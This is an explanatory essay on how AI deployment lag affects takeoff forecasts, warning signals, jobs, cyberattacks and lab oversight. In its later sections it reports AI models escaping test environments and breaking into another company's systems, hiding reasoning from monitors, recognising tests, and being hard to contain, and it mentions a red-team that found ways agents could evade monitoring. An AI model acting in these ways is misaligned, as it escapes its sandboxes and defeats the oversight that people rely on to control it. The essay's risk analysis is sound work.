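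A long deployment lag makes Christiano's slow takeoff less likely, because that scenario requires firms to put each generation of AI to work before a much better one replaces it. If firms take ten years to use what laboratories develop in two, the economy will accelerate only after AI has become much more capable, even if its ability grew smoothly. Davidson estimated a chance of about 15% that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added even $3 trillion a year to the economy. He called the number especially shaky, and he assumed that such AI probably wouldn't exist by 2030.

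In 2021 Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached it in July 2025. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky, because his estimate was only about twice Christiano's and the result concerns the growth of AI's abilities, not its economic effects.

The order of events so far also looks more like the one Yudkowsky described. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, while nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect on their firms' productivity. But AI's abilities have mostly grown in measurable steps, as Christiano expected, and AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. Christiano could still be right if firms begin handing whole jobs to AI in the next few years and a shortage of computing power slows the feedback loop inside AI laboratories.

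## Does the lag give society time to react?

A long deployment lag gives plenty of warning of harms that come from wide use of AI, such as job losses. It gives much less warning of misuse, because criminals can use a new ability long before most firms do, and it may give no warning of a failure inside an AI laboratory. Economic statistics provide little early warning in all three cases, because they change only once AI is doing a lot of work. Tests of AI models and laboratories' own use of them give earlier signals, but few outsiders can see how laboratories use their models.

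### One capability, three warning times

Warning time, the interval between a signal and the harm it warns of, helps only if it is longer than the time people need to respond:

spare time = date of harm − date of signal − time needed to respond

In a hypothetical example, an AI model learns to run a company's computer network by itself. It can find faults, change settings and manage accounts, so it can also break into networks. The lag starts when the model first has this ability inside the laboratory.

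- **Month 1.** During a test, the model gets out of its test environment and into another company's systems.
- **Month 4.** Evaluators publish their results, which are the first public signal.
- **Month 10.** Criminals attack companies with a similar model that anyone can download.
- **Month 52.** Firms have handed over so much of the work that network administrators start to lose their jobs in large numbers.

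| Harm | Warning time | Time needed to respond | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 48 months | 24 months, to expand retraining | 24 months |
| Criminal attacks | 6 months | 9 months, to repair weak networks | None (3 months short) |
| Failure in the laboratory | None | 3 months, to secure the test environment | None |

The job losses come late because thousands of firms must first connect the model to their systems and learn to trust it. The criminals can use the model without these steps, and the laboratory failure can happen without any customers. Even for job losses, a government has the 48 months to react only if it acts on the test results. Unemployment figures would give it no warning, because they record job losses after they have happened.

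### Finding faults while few people depend on the system

The best argument that lag helps is that early adopters discover faults while few firms are exposed to them. Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 jobs, each firm gives it 100 jobs a day, and finding and fixing the fault takes 30 days. During those 30 days, 50 firms using the system can expect one or two more mistakes in total, while 50,000 firms can expect 1,500.

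California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road when they were still a small part of traffic, so few passengers were stranded. A slow rollout also gives insurers time to collect claims and set prices, and regulators time to learn which rules work.

But lessons from early adopters help only if they apply to later systems. By the time a fault surfaces a year after release, the developer may have already replaced the model several times. Some faults also appear only at scale, for example when thousands of firms' agents start to deal with one another, so a small group of early adopters would never encounter them.

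### Why speed matters to workers

A slow rollout also spreads job losses over more years. In a theoretical model, Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, compares economies that eventually automate the same share of jobs at different speeds. Automation follows a logistic curve with rate *k*, so the most jobs that disappear in a year, as a share of all jobs, is

peak loss = share of jobs eventually automated × k / 4

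Suppose automation eventually eliminates 20% of jobs. With *k* = 0.3, it takes about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and at its peak it eliminates 1.5% of all jobs a year. With *k* = 0.9, it takes about five years, and the peak is 4.5% a year.

The same number of people lose their jobs in both economies, but in the faster one they enter retraining programmes almost all at once, so queues lengthen. The wages people could earn after retraining also fall as more of them compete for the remaining jobs. More people therefore give up looking for work, and in the model they never return to the workforce. Firms automate faster than is best for society because they don't bear these harms. Better retraining raises the speed of automation that is best for society, so Levy Yeyati recommends expanding retraining and then letting adoption accelerate, rather than just slowing adoption.

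These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates from data. The main version leaves out retraining by employers and the creation of new kinds of work, and the paper acknowledges that one simplification overstates the fall in wages. The harm from faster automation is probably smaller in reality than in the model, but it is unlikely to be zero.

### What has happened to young workers

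If AI is displacing workers, hiring should fall before total employment does, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. Young people would be affected first. In 2025 del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cited evidence that American companies adopting AI had cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%, while effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%.

The 2026 evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according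 to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

The 19% gap in the US looks large next to the Census Bureau's survey, in which only about 2% of firms had replaced any task with AI. Both figures could be right if the firms replacing tasks are large employers, since the survey counts large and small firms equally. Firms may also need fewer beginners because AI helps experienced staff work faster, which isn't automation as defined here. Some of the gap may be unrelated to AI. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs is probably the earliest employment signal available, but on its own it can't show how much work AI has taken over.

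### Calm statistics and unused capability

Output figures change even later. Suppose that AI does 1% of all work in year 1, that this share doubles every year, and that AI raises total output by a quarter of its share. AI would then add a quarter of a percentage point to economic growth in year 2, half a point in year 3 and a full point in year 4. Growth often changes by a point for other reasons, so economists might not be sure that AI was responsible until it was doing 8% of all work or more.

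Output figures also measure only the work AI does, not the work it could do. They may fall at first while firms reorganise. Wages can be misleading too. In Levy Yeyati's model, fast automation eventually raises wages for people still working in jobs that AI can't do, partly because so many others have left the labour force.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and follow those abilities after different delays. Growth could therefore come years after the point of no return.

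AI could shift political power before it automates ordinary jobs, partly because of cost. Automating those jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the people doing them, but an AI that costs $1 million a day could still be worth running if it gave a political faction a decisive advantage. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. Kokotajlo points out that by 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850.

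The historical comparison is loose, as Kokotajlo admits. Those conquests took centuries, and anyone on the affected coasts could see the ships and forts, so output was a late signal but not the only one. He also accepts that growth could speed up at the same time as the point of no return or years before it. The essay shows that steady output growth is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that danger is close.

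Kokotajlo proposed judging the speed of takeoff by measures other than economic growth, including whether smaller failures come before catastrophic ones and whether people are widely worried about AI. By 2026 there had been several smaller failures and a great deal of worry, while world economic growth was still around 3%. So society has had some warning, but hardly any of it came from economic statistics.

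### How a backlog could be released suddenly

If AI's abilities grow faster than firms use them, unused capabilities build up. A firm usually needs several things before it can automate a task, such as a reliable model, access to its data, legal permission and insurance. If it lacks just one, the task stays unautomated, but the firm can start automating it as soon as it gets the last one.

Suppose AI could do 40% of the work in accounting firms but does only 2%, because insurers won't cover its mistakes. If one large insurer starts covering them and others follow, firms that already have the software and data connections could automate much of the other 38% within a year or two. An adoption survey from the previous year would have shown no sign of this. The change would also be much more abrupt than if the firms had automated a few percent a year, and in Levy Yeyati's model, more abrupt automation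 leads more people to leave work for good.

A recession could have a similar effect by making firms more eager to cut costs. Levy Yeyati cites research showing that routine jobs have disappeared mainly during recessions and haven't come back afterwards.

Kokotajlo describes an extreme version, in which a lag of several years delays robots and self-driving cars while AI research advances quickly. By the time firms deploy the older inventions, far better ones exist, and world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, skipping 30%. Such a jump seems very unlikely in factories, since somebody has to build and install the machines. AT&T's experience also suggests that removing one obstacle often exposes another. Sudden deployment is most plausible in office software, where many firms could switch on a feature they already have. Something similar happened to ChatGPT users when GPT-5 began choosing for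 them when to reason at length.

### Misuse doesn't wait for adoption

An attacker can do harm with one working copy of a model, without reorganising an office or obtaining a licence, and can tolerate a high failure rate. If one attempt costs $168 and only one in 20 succeeds, each successful break-in costs $3,360 on average, which could be worth paying for a criminal who expects a large ransom.

The $168 comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its results show how quickly this ability grew in 2026. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a small company with weak defences, which would have taken a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step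 AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on an industrial control system on which every previous model had failed.

AISI then built a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, the figure used above.

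So models went from sometimes beating a weak network to reliably beating a hardened one in less than eight months, barely longer than the warning time for attacks in the hypothetical timeline. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks today. Models still fail many tests by another evaluator, Irregular. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

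Real attacks followed within months. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations in months rather than years. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The rise began about five months after AISI's first result and three months after the Five Eyes warning. Its link to AISI's result is loose, because the attackers mostly used cheap open models on well-known weaknesses, not the models AISI had tested.

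Statistics on attacks may also be late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws. If that report covered the same kinds of attack, the rise took about two months to become visible.

### Defenders use AI too

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such worries that defenders adopt AI as well, and there is good evidence that they do. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates by November, and the Linux kernel project (which maintains the core of a widely used operating system) had fixed more than a thousand in one month. The NCSC also believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, and that current attack tools are easy to detect because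 they generate so much conspicuous activity.

However, once a flaw has been found and a fix written, every organisation that runs the software still has to install the fix, and some will delay because an update could interrupt their work. An AI that defends a network by itself also needs a higher success rate than one that attacks it, because a mistake could shut down a hospital's systems. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

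Deployment lag slows defenders but hardly affects attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is therefore strongest for well-run organisations that update quickly, and weakest for those with old equipment that is hard to replace. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That is plenty of time for a company that only needs to install updates, but perhaps not for one that has to replace the control systems in dozens of plants.

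### Models that nobody outside can use

The public can't respond to an ability it doesn't know about. In November more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that these models had been very hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

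Most of these sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But one serious incident is public. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July an AI model under test found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Because the model was unreleased, no one could have foreseen the incident from surveys of users or studies of early adopters.

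Keeping models internal would prevent customers from misusing them, but outsiders would no longer find faults through small-scale use, which is one of the main benefits of a slow rollout. It could also lengthen the measured deployment lag even while the laboratory used the model every day. Anthropic accepted part of this point in its reply to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

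### Which signals come first?

The table ranks possible signals from earliest to latest. The ranking and the judgements about how often each signal misleads are rough, and the order would differ for some technologies.

| Signal | When it moves | How often it misleads | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of models | Before release, or within weeks of it | Often, in both directions | Laboratories and their evaluators; others if they publish |
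| Internal use at laboratories | Before release or soon after | Sometimes, because laboratories are unusual workplaces | Laboratory staff and a few outside evaluators |
| Pilot results | Months to years before wide use | Often, because firms prefer to publicise successes | The firm and its supplier |
| Orders and integrators' spare capacity | Months before installation | Sometimes; of little use for software | Suppliers, integrators and trade bodies |
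| Adoption surveys | As use spreads | Sometimes, because any use counts | Everyone |
| Output and employment statistics | After AI has changed a lot of work | Rarely about past changes, often about what is coming | Everyone |

Evaluations can overstate what AI will do at work, because real jobs are messier than tests, but they can also understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues warned in February that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release. Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

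For physical automation, equipment orders and integrators' spare capacity deserve more attention than they get. Factories need time to install robots, so a surge in orders or a year's backlog at integrators would show that deployment was about to speed up. There is no similar warning for software, because an office can start using an agent without ordering any equipment.

Waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms but leaves less time to react. Suppose a major disruption follows in one year out of ten, and evaluations trigger an alarm before 90% of disruptions but also in 30% of quiet years. An alarm then means a 25% chance of disruption. Suppose also that pilots trigger an alarm before 60% of disruptions and in 10% of quiet years, independently of the evaluations. When both trigger alarms, the chance of disruption is 67%, but a government that waited for both would miss 46% of disruptions.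 It therefore makes sense to take cheap, reversible steps, such as repairing weak networks, when evaluations give cause for concern, and to keep expensive measures for when other signals also point to disruption.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends basing security measures on what AI can do, while letting help for workers follow observed changes in the labour market. The advice on security fits the 2026 evidence well. The approach to helping workers seems too slow if a backlog of AI capabilities could be deployed suddenly, because a government can't create thousands of training places in a few months.

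According to the same report, the automation of AI research is the most important leading indicator of rapid gains in ability. It suggests that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. By August, Claude was leading more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, up from almost none six months earlier. Leading research may not be the same as substantially automating it, but an indicator rising this fast could pass 50% between two annual reviews.

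Until recently, outsiders had to infer how AI companies used their models internally from what the companies chose to publish. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

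This kind of access can reveal problems that no public signal would. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers tested the company's monitoring for three weeks and described several ways an AI agent could avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) when the testing started. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

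Redactions and delays still limit what everyone else can do with the findings. In the hypothetical timeline, a two-month delay in publishing the test results would cut the warning of criminal attacks from six months to four. Companies with weak networks would find out too late, even though the evaluators had known in time.
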